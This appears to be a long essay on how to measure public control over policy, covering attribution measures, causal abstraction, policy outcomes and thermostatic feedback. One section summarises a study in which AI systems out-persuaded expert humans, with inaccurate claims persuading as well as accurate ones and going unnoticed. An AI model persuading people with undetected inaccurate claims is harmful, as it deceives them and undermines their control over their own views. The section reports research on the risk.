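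In the town with the AI system's message, the result depends on how residents depart from the message, and two accounts fit the same records. In the first, residents occasionally choose an option some number of places down the list from the promoted one. In the second, they usually adopt the promoted option, but with probability 2/15 they ignore the message and pick one of the four options at random.

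| How residents depart from the message | Public's contribution if counted after the message | If counted before it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| They move down the list from the promoted option | 0.63 bits | 0 | 0.31 |
| They sometimes ignore the message | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The message gets the rest of the 2 bits. Janzing and colleagues accept that contributions can differ between models that fit the same data, and argue that this may even be desirable. But because of this difference, the town's records of messages and wishes can't determine the Shapley value. The simpler measure gives 0.63 bits under both accounts. It is also a natural choice here because the message comes before the wishes, and Janzing and colleagues consider it reasonable where time fixes the order.

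A harder problem is deciding where the graph should begin. If a researcher leaves the message out, the measure attributes the full 2 bits to the public. If the researcher adds residents' schooling, friends and newspapers, the public's contribution may shrink to almost nothing, even in a town without AI. Yet few people would say those residents don't govern themselves. The measure also gives the same result for a true warning that a bridge is about to collapse and a lie that has the same effect on opinion. It can show that wishes originate in an AI system's messages, but whether that undermines residents' control depends on how the messages work.

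### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how AI systems affect people's preferences. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to a text chat with a human persuader, an AI system that argued for the proposal, or an AI system that discussed something unrelated. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human. The persuasive chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterward, participants rated the proposal again.

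| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points, compared with the unrelated chat | AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI system, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. The AI systems lost their lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues made them write at human length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of 294 words almost at once. This restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims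 predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased donations by about 7p per person, and the AI system increased them by about 21p.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

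Because the researchers assigned partners at random, the experiments measure the conversations' effect on attitudes without confounding. They don't measure how attitudes affect policy, and their estimates are for single conversations with paid volunteers. If an AI system had one such conversation with 10% of a town's residents, and those residents didn't influence the others, average support would be about 1.3 points higher at first and 0.2 points higher some months later. A message that determines the town's favourite in nine years out of ten would have far more influence. Repeated conversations might sustain or add to the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

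Their findings on accuracy are more worrying for anyone who hopes AI systems will mainly inform people. Participants' suspicion that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Residents who had been misled would therefore probably not notice, and asking them whether their wishes were their own would not reveal it.

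## From individual preferences to public opinion as a single cause

If an AI system raises support for a policy by 13 points on a 100-point scale among a tenth of a town's residents, average support rises by 1.3 points. Average support rises by the same amount if a newspaper raises every resident's support by 1.3 points. The council may still respond differently to the two changes, because the AI system gives some residents a new opinion, while the newspaper may not change anyone's vote.

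The variable P in the four-option town has the same ambiguity. The public's favourite is a library if every resident wants one, but also if 26% do and the others split almost evenly between roads, a park and a bus line. Treating P as a single cause assumes that the council responds the same way in both cases.

Causal abstraction replaces many detailed variables with a few summary variables while preserving the effects of interventions. A summary is sound if setting it to a given value has the same effect regardless of which combination of details produces that value. Majority support, the median position and indices of national mood summarise the preferences of thousands or millions of people. Each is sound for some institutions and outcomes but not for others.

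### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines explain the problem with a simplified medical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers believe that total cholesterol, the sum of the two, causes heart disease.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
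| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In an example from Spirtes and Scheines, setting total cholesterol to "medium" leads to a heart disease risk of either 10% or 80%, depending on whether HDL or LDL is high. They call such an intervention ambiguous. Observational data would hide the ambiguity. With the HDL and LDL frequencies they assume, 61% of people with medium cholesterol have heart disease, although neither way of setting cholesterol to medium produces that risk.

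A randomised trial could mislead too. It would give one figure for the drug it tested, but its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the whole range of possible effects, weighting them by likelihood, or admitting that the effect is unknown.

In a second version of the example, the risk is 0.3 whenever total cholesterol is medium, whichever substance is high. Total cholesterol is then a sound summary for predicting heart disease, but still not for a disease that only HDL affects. Similarly, national support for a proposal may be enough to predict the result of a referendum but not of a vote in parliament.

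### Nine voters in three districts

Suppose nine voters live in three districts of three. A measure passes if it has majority support in at least two districts. There are 126 ways to choose which five of the nine voters support it:

| Supporters in the three districts, in any order | Number of ways | Districts with a majority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 81 | 2 | Passes |
| 3, 2, 0 | 18 | 2 | Passes |
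| 3, 1, 1 | 27 | 1 | Fails |

The measure passes in 99 of the 126 ways to choose five supporters from the nine voters and fails in the other 27, so "set support to five of nine" has no single effect. If all 126 ways were equally likely, the measure would pass with probability 0.79. But a campaign that spread its five supporters as evenly as possible across the districts would always succeed, and one that won over a whole district and one voter in each of the others would always fail. A measure can even do worse with more support. Four supporters are enough if they form majorities in two districts, but five are not enough if three live in one district and one lives in each of the other two.

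Replacing the overall total with three district totals solves the problem. Voters within a district are interchangeable, so each combination of district totals leads to one result. This reduces 512 possible patterns of votes to 64 combinations. The number of districts with a majority is also a sound summary, and it has only four values. Both summaries depend on the district boundaries, so anyone who redrew them would have to count again.

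### Defining a sound summary

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a general definition of when a summary model is consistent with a detailed one, called an exact transformation. An intervention's effect can be predicted by working out what it does in the detailed model and then summarising the result, or by summarising the intervention first and then using the summary model. The transformation is exact if both methods give the same probabilities for every intervention under consideration.

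The definition also requires that interventions can build on each other in the summary model as they do in the detailed one. If canvassers can win over one district and then another, the summary model must allow for this. Total cholesterol does not meet the definition because two treatments that look identical in the summary have different effects. Rubenstein and colleagues report that experiments on diet reached contradictory conclusions about total cholesterol.

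Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this definition is too permissive because it lets researchers choose which interventions in the two models correspond. In one of their examples, one variable copies another in the first model, while the two are independent in the second. The first model could describe a town whose council copies the majority's wishes, and the second a town whose council ignores them. If researchers consider only interventions on wishes in the first town, and only interventions that set wishes and decisions to the same value in the second, each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though residents' wishes determine the council's decisions only in the first town.

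A second objection is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide differences between models. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) argues that its framework avoids this objection by requiring consistency independently of the probabilities. Under Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition, the rule for summarising states also determines which interventions correspond, and the two models must agree in every possible set of circumstances.

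They also describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters and young single people. Because members of a group respond alike to two campaign advertisements, group totals are a sound summary for studying the advertisements. But making the third voter vote yes can't be represented as setting a group total, because the total also depends on how the other 32 members vote. A summary that works for national advertising may therefore be useless for door-to-door canvassing.

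### When an average or a median is enough

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that using averages is sound in one important case, where outcomes are weighted sums of causes and interventions set all the causes together. The average cause then determines the average outcome, apart from noise, if every cause has the same total effect across all the outcomes.

This condition can be applied to a national mood index, which combines answers on many issues into one score for how much the public wants government to do. Suppose the index averages how many extra dollars per head people want for health and for schools. The government responds as follows:

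| Change in what people want | Change in health spending | Change in school spending | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 more for health | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.60 |
| $1 more for schools | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.60 |

When the index rises by one dollar, people want $2 more spending in all, and total spending rises by $1.20 whichever service they want it for. The index is therefore a sound summary for total spending but not for health spending, which rises by $1 if all the new demand is for health and by only $0.40 if it is all for schools. If demand for health had a larger effect on total spending than demand for schools, the index would not be sound for total spending either.

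The median position suits a different institution. Suppose three residents want to spend $20, $30 and $40 on the library, and the council sets the amount by putting pairs of proposals to a majority vote of residents. If each resident votes for the proposal closer to the amount they want, the one closer to $30 wins. If the third resident came to want $100, the average wish would rise from $30 to $50, but the result would stay the same. The median is therefore a sound summary here, unlike the average. The reverse would be true if the council instead spent the average of residents' wishes.

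### Summaries that are nearly right

Exact soundness is rare, so Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far a summary model's predictions can differ from those of the detailed model. For the nine voters, a summary model might predict that a measure passes if and only if at least five people support it. If each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, this model's largest error is 1, because it is wrong about some arrangements of five supporters.

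But the worst case may be irrelevant. As they point out, someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't usually consider doing so by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. They therefore add an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each way of carrying out a summary intervention. They average the error over these ways, then take the highest average across summary interventions. The error for the nine voters is 27/126, or 0.21, if all arrangements of a given number of supporters are equally likely, and 0 if campaigns always spread their supporters as evenly as possible across districts.

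A summary can therefore be good for one kind of campaign and bad for another. It may also stop working when circumstances change, such as when a new party takes office, so *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors across environments as well as interventions.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated systems to test over thirty ways of judging a summary. Each system had a generally accepted explanation and some deliberately broken alternatives. The only measures that reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones were based on interventions and tested variables that the explanation left out. Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, passed every test and could converge with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

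Nobody can run 30 controlled interventions on a nation's opinion, and real electorates have no accepted explanation to check against. The result still suggests how to test whether average support is a sound summary. Besides showing that policy follows the average, researchers have to ask whether policy changes when the average stays the same but different people hold the opinions.

### Leaving out irrelevant detail

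Sound summaries can also contain more detail than the outcome requires. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) uses the term "proportionality" for how well changes in a cause line up with changes in its effect, without irrelevant detail. The usual example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet object, "the object was red" is a more proportional description of the cause than "the object was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

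Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, measure proportionality as 1 minus Bourrat's normalised variation of information, which they show is the same as mutual information divided by joint entropy. It is 1 if each value of the cause leads to its own value of the effect. If all 512 patterns of nine votes are equally likely, the possible descriptions of the cause compare as follows:

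| Description of the cause | Possible values | Information about the result | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every individual vote | 512 | 1 bit | 0.11 |
| Three district totals | 64 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Number of districts with a majority | 4 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Total support | 10 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Whether most of the nine support the measure | 2 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Total support is more proportional than the three district totals, although it gives less information about the result. Gebharter and Eronen show that, in general, a summary may be more proportional than the details it replaces but can never be more specific, meaning that it never gives finer control over the effect. They conclude that specificity is the better guide to a cause's power.

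It therefore makes sense to consider only summaries that lose no information, and to choose the most proportional of these. Here that means choosing the number of districts with a majority. Recording only whether at least two districts have majorities would score a perfect 1, but this merely restates the rule for passing the measure.

Gebharter and Eronen also show that a summary is at least as proportional as the details if every way of realising it has the same effect. They doubt that this condition is often met, because effects usually have many interacting causes. If one way of realising a summary produces the effect with probability 0.70 and another with probability 0.69, the condition fails. A difference that small would hardly matter for public opinion, so there is good reason to ask how large a summary's errors are instead of whether it has any.

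### Can a summary carry more information than the details?

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues argued that summary variables can carry more causal information than detailed ones. They measured this with effective information, which is the mutual information between cause and effect when interventions set the cause to each of its states equally often.

Suppose a measure passes only if all nine voters support it. If interventions produce all 512 patterns of votes equally often, the measure passes once in 512 times, so the votes carry only 0.02 bits of information about the result. If we instead summarize the votes as either "unanimous support" or "anything else", and interventions set each value half the time, the summary carries 1 bit.

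The objection is that the two calculations use different interventions. Setting the summary to "unanimous support" half the time means producing one pattern of votes half the time, instead of once in 512 times. The individual votes would also carry 1 bit if interventions on them produced that pattern half the time, and both calculations would give 0.02 bits if they used the original frequencies. Gebharter and Eronen's result supports this objection, because when they use the same frequencies for the summary and the details, the summary never scores higher than the details.

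Weighting the summary's values equally might suit someone who could only choose whether the votes are unanimous. But it doesn't show that "the public" has powers beyond those of its members. The individual votes also have a channel capacity of 1 bit, because capacity is calculated using the best choice of interventions.

### What averages hide

Researchers may want to know average support for a policy even when it isn't a sound summary of people's opinions. In that case, any effect they attribute to average support depends on who holds the opinions and how they came to hold them. Four kinds of detail seem especially likely to matter.

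Where supporters live matters whenever districts elect representatives. Suppose the nine voters live in three districts of three, with two supporters in each of the first two districts and one in the third. A campaigner could make the measure fail by persuading the one opponent in the first district to support it and one supporter in the second to oppose it. Support would stay at five of nine, so a national poll would show no change. Campaigns that can talk to voters individually, as AI systems can, are well placed to do this.

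Wealth matters if officials give more weight to richer residents. Suppose library spending is three-quarters of what a rich resident wants plus one-quarter of what a poor one wants. If the rich resident wants $40 and the poor one wants $20, spending is $35. If their wishes are swapped, spending is $25, even though the average wish is still $30.

Intensity matters because people don't base their vote on every issue. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a library and 40 don't, and councillors lose the vote of anyone who feels strongly and doesn't get their way. If only the opponents feel strongly, councillors lose 40 votes by building the library and none by refusing. If only the supporters feel strongly, councillors lose 60 votes by refusing and none by building it. Support is 60% in both cases, but councillors who want to be re-elected would build the library only in the second.

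Organisation can matter even if everyone cares equally. Two hundred supporters who belong to the same association can fill a public hearing or pay for a lawsuit, while two hundred who don't know of each other may do neither, even though a survey would count both groups the same way.

Researchers can add such details to the summary, but they soon run out of data. Dividing people by three districts, three income levels, two levels of intensity and membership of an association gives 36 groups, so a survey of 1,000 people would average only 28 per group.

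## Enacted policies or states of the world as the outcome

Researchers who have settled on a summary of public opinion still have to choose the outcome variable. Suppose a town's air is smoky because many homes burn wood, and residents come to want a ban on wood stoves. Their change of mind might affect any of the following:

| Outcome variable | In the town | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
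| A representative's vote | A councillor votes for the ban | The councillor's own views and party |
| An enacted law | The council passes the ban | The other councillors |
| Money spent | The budget pays for two inspectors | Tax revenue and other demands on it |
| A service delivered | Inspectors visit homes | Vacancies and inspectors' own judgement |
| A condition | The air gets cleaner | Wind, traffic and neighbouring towns |

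Matsusaka's work on challenged laws measured legislators' votes, and Lax and Phillips's study of 39 state policies measured enacted laws. Residents could have a strong influence on both but almost none on air quality.

In *On Policy Responsiveness*, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien distinguishes policy decisions from the "outputs" that governments actually implement, and both from the outcomes that result. Decisions and outputs often differ, even where one would expect them to match. Outputs and outcomes are close where governments mostly control what happens, as with access to abortion. They can be far apart for economic growth, which typically depends much more on other influences than on policy.

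### A chain with two links

Suppose residents want the ban in half of years, and the council's policy matches their wish 90% of the time. The air then matches the policy 70% of the time, so it is clean in 70% of years with a ban and 30% of years without one. If residents want the ban, the chance of clean air is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66,

and if they don't, it is 0.34.

| Measure | Wishes to policy | Policy to air | Wishes to air |
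|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.12 | 0.075 |

Average effects multiply along a chain, as before, so the effect of wishes on the air is 40% of their effect on policy. Mutual information falls much further, to about a seventh of its value between wishes and policy, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the effect when a yes-or-no link is weak and both wishes are equally common. Estimating the effect on the air with the same relative precision as the effect on policy would take about 16 times as many years of records.

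Mutual information can't rise along such a chain. If wishes P affect the result R only through the law L, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(P; R) ≤ I(P; L).

To see why, count the information that L and R together provide about P in two different orders:

I(P; L) + I(P; R | L) = I(P; R) + I(P; L | R).

Someone who knows whether there is a ban learns nothing more about residents' wishes from the air, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(P; R) can't exceed I(P; L).

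The inequality can fail if wishes affect the result other than through the policy. Residents who dislike smoke might stop using their stoves without any ban. If the council ignored them, their wishes would convey 0 bits about the law but could still convey up to 1 bit about the air.

The inequality can also fail if officials adjust policy to circumstances. Suppose residents want the town hall warm half the weeks and cool the other half, and the weather independently makes it warm or cool equally often. Whenever the hall isn't as residents want, a caretaker runs a machine that heats or cools it. The hall always matches their wishes, which is 1 bit of control. But the caretaker runs the machine half the time whatever residents want, so their wishes give 0 bits of information about whether it is on. The inequality doesn't apply because the weather affects both the caretaker's decision and the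 hall's temperature. A government that adjusted its policies to changing conditions could likewise look unresponsive to a researcher who recorded only the policies.

### Party control and conditions in the American states

Voters influence conditions partly by choosing who governs. In *Noisy Retrospection*, Dynes and Holbein (2020) tested whether the party controlling a state's government affects the state's economy, schools, crime, health and environment. They used data from 1960 to 2016 and focused on 28 outcomes, including incomes, unemployment, murder rates and carbon dioxide emissions.

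Simple comparisons suggest that party control of state government matters a great deal. Of 112 comparisons between Democratic and Republican control, 69 showed a statistically significant difference. For example, states where Democrats held both chambers and the governorship had lower incomes and more murders. But party control may not have caused these differences, since states differ in many other ways and voters may change the party in power because of the economy.

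Dynes and Holbein therefore used two other designs. The first, difference-in-differences, compares how conditions change after a state switches party with how they change elsewhere, and their version also allowed for each state's own trend. The second, regression discontinuity, compares cases where a party barely won control with cases where it barely missed, assuming that chance largely decides which happens.

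In the first design, they estimated the effect of switching control of either chamber or the governorship on each outcome four years later. Only 2 of the 84 estimates were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance. The average effect was 0.8% of a standard deviation. The regression discontinuity estimates were also close to zero, though less precise. Unified control of all three institutions made no detectable difference either.

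A null result like this is informative only if the estimates are precise enough to rule out effects that would matter. In the first design, the typical estimate ruled out falls of more than 5.5% of a standard deviation and rises of more than 6.7%. Effects within that range are small by the usual statistical standards, but some might still matter to residents. For example, if murder rates had a standard deviation of 3 per 100,000 people, a rise of 6.7% of a standard deviation would mean about 20 more murders a year in a state of 10 million.

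The results also don't show whether the weak link is the one from party control to policy or the one from policy to conditions. *Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu 2017) examined how party control affected state policy from 1936 to 2014, and Dynes and Holbein describe the effects it found as immediate but modest. Johnson, Mitchell and Yamarik found that unified control significantly affected six of ten measures of fiscal policy. If a change of party moved policy by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of policy moved a condition by 0.3 standard deviations, the total effect would be 0.03 standard deviations. Most of Dynes and Holbein's estimates couldn't distinguish an effect that small from zero, even though policy would have a considerable effect on the condition.

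Party control alone explained about 2.6% of the variation in outcomes. Adding lasting differences between states, changes common to all states and each state's trend raised the share explained to 89% on average. The lasting differences may include the effects of laws that both parties have left in place for decades, so the low figure for party control does not show that government hardly matters.

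Dynes and Holbein suggest several explanations for the null results. Policies may need longer than four years to work, although the estimates for up to eight years, which they treat with caution, were also near zero. The parties may also reach similar results by different means. For instance, Republicans may lower the abortion rate by limiting abortion clinics, and Democrats by widening access to birth control.

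Fear of voters may also push both parties towards the same results. If the Greens and the Blues in the four-option town both always obeyed residents, changing the party in power would not affect the budget, but residents would have 2 bits of control over it. Dynes and Holbein doubt that this explains their results, because the parties enact different policies. Their own abortion example weakens this argument by showing how different policies could lead to the same result. Finding that party control has no effect is therefore not evidence that conditions are insensitive to what the public wants.

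### Mayors, police and crime

One way to find the weak link in the chain is to measure several outcomes along it. De Benedictis-Kessner, Harvey and colleagues (2024) did this in *The partisanship of mayors has no detectable effect on police spending*, using almost three decades of elections in nearly 400 American cities. They compared cities three years after electing a Democratic or a Republican mayor, with a regression discontinuity design and two kinds of difference-in-differences.

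The mayor's party had no detectable effect on police spending, the number of officers, arrests or crime. The largest estimated effects were about 2.5% of the average for officers per head and 1.2% for police spending. For crime, the regression discontinuity design ruled out an increase of more than 0.32 crimes per 100 residents from electing a Democrat, compared with an average of 6.6. It could not rule out smaller increases, of up to 320 crimes a year in a city of 100,000.

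The null result for arrests is weaker. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues calculated that the same design had only a 70% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 arrests per 100 residents.

A mayor's party seems not to change policing, in which case it can't affect crime through policing, even though other research they cite finds that hiring more police reduces crime. They suggest that city councils, state governments, tight budgets, civil service rules and police unions all limit what a mayor can do. Earlier research did find, however, that Democratic mayors spend more overall.

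There is less evidence about the link between laws and the services people receive. *Police as Policymakers* (2026) notes that scholars of representation have mostly compared public preferences with enacted legislation and paid less attention to how officials deliver policies in face-to-face encounters. A study that measures only enacted laws would miss any influence residents gain or lose in those encounters.

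### How finely to describe the outcome

Researchers also have to decide how much detail to record. Suppose residents are equally likely to want a strict or a lax limit on smoke, and the council always enacts the one they want. Fine particles average 11 micrograms per cubic metre under the strict limit and 12 under the lax one, a difference that affects nobody's health or comfort. The recorded outcome depends on residents' wishes by 1 bit if researchers record the particle level to the nearest microgram, but by 0 bits if they record only whether it is above or below 20.

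As with descriptions of the cause, finer categories can never reduce the mutual information, so a researcher could make a public look more influential by recording distinctions that nobody cares about. Coarse categories can hide influence that matters to people, since levels of 21 and 60 would count as equal in the same records. The average causal effect avoids this problem because it is 1 microgram in the first case and 39 micrograms if residents' wishes decide between 21 and 60.

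With few records, finer categories also make influence appear where there is none. If wishes had no effect, the mutual information estimated from 50 years of records, with two wishes and ten equally likely outcomes, would still average more than 0.1 bits by chance. That is more than the 0.075 bits of real influence that residents had over the air in the two-link chain.

### Weighting changes by how much people value them

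An alternative is to weight each possible outcome by how much people value it. Let V(o) be the value of outcome o to residents who have the new wish x, and let x* be their old wish. The value-weighted sensitivity is

Σ_o V(o) × [Pr(o | do(x)) − Pr(o | do(x*))].

If clean air is worth $50 per head to residents who want the stove ban, their change of mind gains them 0.32 × $50 = $16. Some people also value a law for its own sake, perhaps because it recognises a right or condemns a practice. If residents would pay $5 for the ban even if it did nothing for the air, they gain another 0.8 × $5 = $4. The measure can therefore count both the policy and the condition.

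Splitting a category doesn't change the result if people value the new categories equally, so separating 11 from 12 micrograms would have no effect. Unlike mutual information, the measure also shows whether influence works in residents' favour. If the council did the opposite of what they wanted 90% of the time, the gain from cleaner air would become a loss of $16.

The values are hard to choose. If a rich resident would pay $200 for clean air and a poor one $20, adding up dollars gives the rich resident ten times the weight, even though the poor resident may suffer more from the smoke. Giving every resident 100 points to divide among outcomes would treat them equally in one sense, but it would hide the fact that some have far more at stake. The values must also be the ones residents hold after changing their minds. Otherwise, a council that did what residents now want might be judged to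 have made things worse.

### Judging a government by its policies or by conditions

The main advantage of policies as outcomes is that researchers can observe them and say who made them. A law has a text, a date and a record of who voted for it, whereas a fall in crime may have dozens of causes, including decisions by several levels of government. In a survey that Dynes and Holbein cite, political scientists rated state and local governments as halfway between "somewhat" and "not very" influential on the economy over two years, and as more influential on crime and schools. Wlezien adds that policymakers may have less incentive to act when it is unclear who is responsible for conditions.

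People's preferences are usually about conditions rather than policies. Most people who want a stove ban want to breathe cleaner air, and an unenforced ban gives them little of what they wanted. Conditions may also be easier for the public to observe than policies. Wlezien suggests that people may partly infer what a government has done from conditions they can observe, such as pollution.

Enacting the policies people want can conflict with producing the conditions they want. Wlezien notes that politicians who focus on outcomes may reject the public's policy preferences if they expect results that the public doesn't want. Suppose residents ask for wider roads because they want shorter journeys, but the council expects wider roads to attract more traffic and pays for buses instead. The council has gone against residents' wishes about policy, and it fulfills their wishes about travel only if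 journeys get shorter. A council that claims to know better than residents how to achieve their aims therefore needs to be judged by the conditions it produces.

It would be unfair, however, to blame a government for what no policy could control. In the two-link chain, wind and traffic also affect the air, so residents' wishes could have an effect of only 0.4 on it even if the council always obeyed them. The actual effect of 0.32 is 80% of that. But this comparison considers only one policy. If paying for cleaner heating would make the air clean in 95% of years, compared with 30% if the council did nothing, residents' wishes could have an effect of 0.65, and the actual effect would be only about half of that.

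## When policy and opinion react to each other

If a ban on wood stoves clears a town's air, residents will probably stop asking for stricter rules, so the policy will have changed their opinion. A survey taken after the ban might find little demand for action on smoke, and a researcher who compared that result with the strict law could wrongly conclude that the council ignores the public.

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, modelled this kind of feedback. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. In the model, people likewise ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want, and ask less insistently as the policy gets closer to what they want.

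### Two equations

Let X_t be the level of policy that the public wants in year t, and Y_t the level it has. The public's relative preference, or wish for more, is the gap between them:

R_t = X_t − Y_t.

If R_t is negative, people want less. Surveys usually measure R_t instead of X_t, because few people could say how large the defence budget should be. Pollsters ask whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount. Researchers then subtract the percentage who answer "too much" from the percentage who answer "too little", and call the result net support.

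Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, a comparison of three countries, use two equations. One describes how the public reacts to policy, and the other how policy reacts to the public:

R_t = a + b₁Y_t + b₂W_t + e_t

Y_t − Y_{t−1} = c + d₁R_{t−1} + d₂Z_{t−1} + u_t

W_t stands in for the level of policy people want, which the surveys don't measure. For defence, it is how much people dislike Russia. Z_{t−1} covers other influences on policy, such as the party in government and the public debt. The coefficient b₁ is the change in net support when policy rises by one unit, and should be negative if people behave like a thermostat. d₁ is the change in policy for each point of net support a year earlier, when governments make most of their budget decisions, and should be positive if policy follows opinion. b₂ and d₂ are the effects of W and Z, a and c are constants, and e_t and u_t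 stand for everything else.

### Short-run effect, long-run effect and speed

Suppose residents want the town to spend $30 per head on the library, and it does. Later they want $40, and each year the council closes half of the remaining gap.

| Years since the change of mind | Amount wanted | Spending | Gain in spending so far | Wish for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 | $30 | $0 | $10 |
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
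| 2 | 40 | 37.50 | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 40 | 38.75 | 8.75 | 1.25 |

After three years residents have nearly everything they asked for, and a survey would find little demand for more.

The short-run effect of the change of mind is the $5 gained in the first year, and the long-run effect is the $10 that spending eventually gains. Speed is the share of the remaining distance to the final level that spending covers each year, here a half. None of these numbers determines the other two, as a comparison of five councils shows:

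| Council's rule | Gain after 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes half of the gap each year | $5 | $8.75 | $10 |
| Closes a tenth of the gap each year | 1 | 2.71 | 10 |
| Gives residents half of what they want at once, then stops | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives them half at once, then closes a tenth of the gap each year | 5 | 5.95 | 10 |
| Changes spending by one and a half times the gap each year | 15 | 11.25 | 10 |

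A study that measured only the first year would give three of these councils the same score, although one of them never delivers more than half of what residents want. The last council has the largest short-run effect, but it overshoots what residents want, and they spend the second year asking for cuts.

### Strong control with little correlation

Suppose that residents always want to spend $30 and that the council always budgets $30, but that unexpected grants or bills push spending $4 above or below the plan, with equal probability. Researchers survey residents before and after each budget takes effect. Four sequences are equally likely:

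| Spending last year | Spending this year | Change | Wish for more before | Wish for more after | Average of the two surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26 | $26 | $0 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| 26 | 34 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 34 | 26 | −8 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| 34 | 34 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The change in spending has a correlation of 0.71 with the earlier survey, −0.71 with the later one and 0 with their average. If residents came to want $40, the council would budget $40 the next year, but a researcher who averaged each year's two surveys would not detect this control.

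Hartley and Russett found in 1992 that the American public did not change how much more defence spending it wanted in response to policy. Wlezien attributes this finding partly to their combining all of a year's polls into one figure. Most of the public's reaction to a defence budget appears in polls taken just after Congress decides it, so a yearly average mixes opinions from before and after the reaction and may hide it.

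Better control can leave even less evidence. If a council learned of every change in what people wanted and adjusted spending before the next survey, every survey would measure the wish for more spending as zero. Budgets would change without any recorded wish preceding the changes. Transfer entropy from surveys to budgets would also be 0, because a survey result that never varies can't improve a prediction of the budget.

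### Removing the loop from the graph

Causal graphs can't contain loops, but opinion that affects policy and policy that affects opinion seem to form one. The solution is to give each year its own copy of every variable. The arrows are then as follows:

- The amount wanted and the level of policy in a year both affect that year's wish for more.
- This year's wish for more affects next year's policy.
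- This year's policy also affects next year's policy directly, because budgets usually start from the previous one.
- The amount wanted this year affects the amount wanted next year.

The graph has no cycles because every arrow points either to a later year or to the wish for more spending within the same year. This year's spending is a confounder because high spending reduces the wish for more and raises next year's spending. The wish for more and next year's spending can therefore be negatively correlated even if the government responds to opinion. This is one reason to study changes in policy instead of its level.

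Separating the years also lets us specify which intervention we mean. In the town where the council closes half of the gap each year, suppose residents are content but a faulty poll convinces the council that they want $10 more. Spending rises by $5, residents start asking for cuts, and the excess falls to $2.50 and then to $1.25. Changing the wish expressed in one year therefore raises spending by $5 in the short run but has no long-run effect. A lasting $10 increase in the amount residents want also raises spending by $5 at first, but by $10 in the long run.

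This approach depends on knowing who reacts first. Annual budgets help because most decisions fall in a known part of the year. If officials and the public reacted to each other every week, annual data would again contain effects in both directions, and the graph would need weekly copies of each variable.

### American spending from 1977 to 1991

Wlezien tested the public's side of the model with American surveys and federal appropriations, the amounts that Congress authorises. He related yearly changes in net support to changes in inflation-adjusted appropriations. To allow for changes in what people wanted, he used dislike of the Soviet Union for defence and economic expectations for social programmes.

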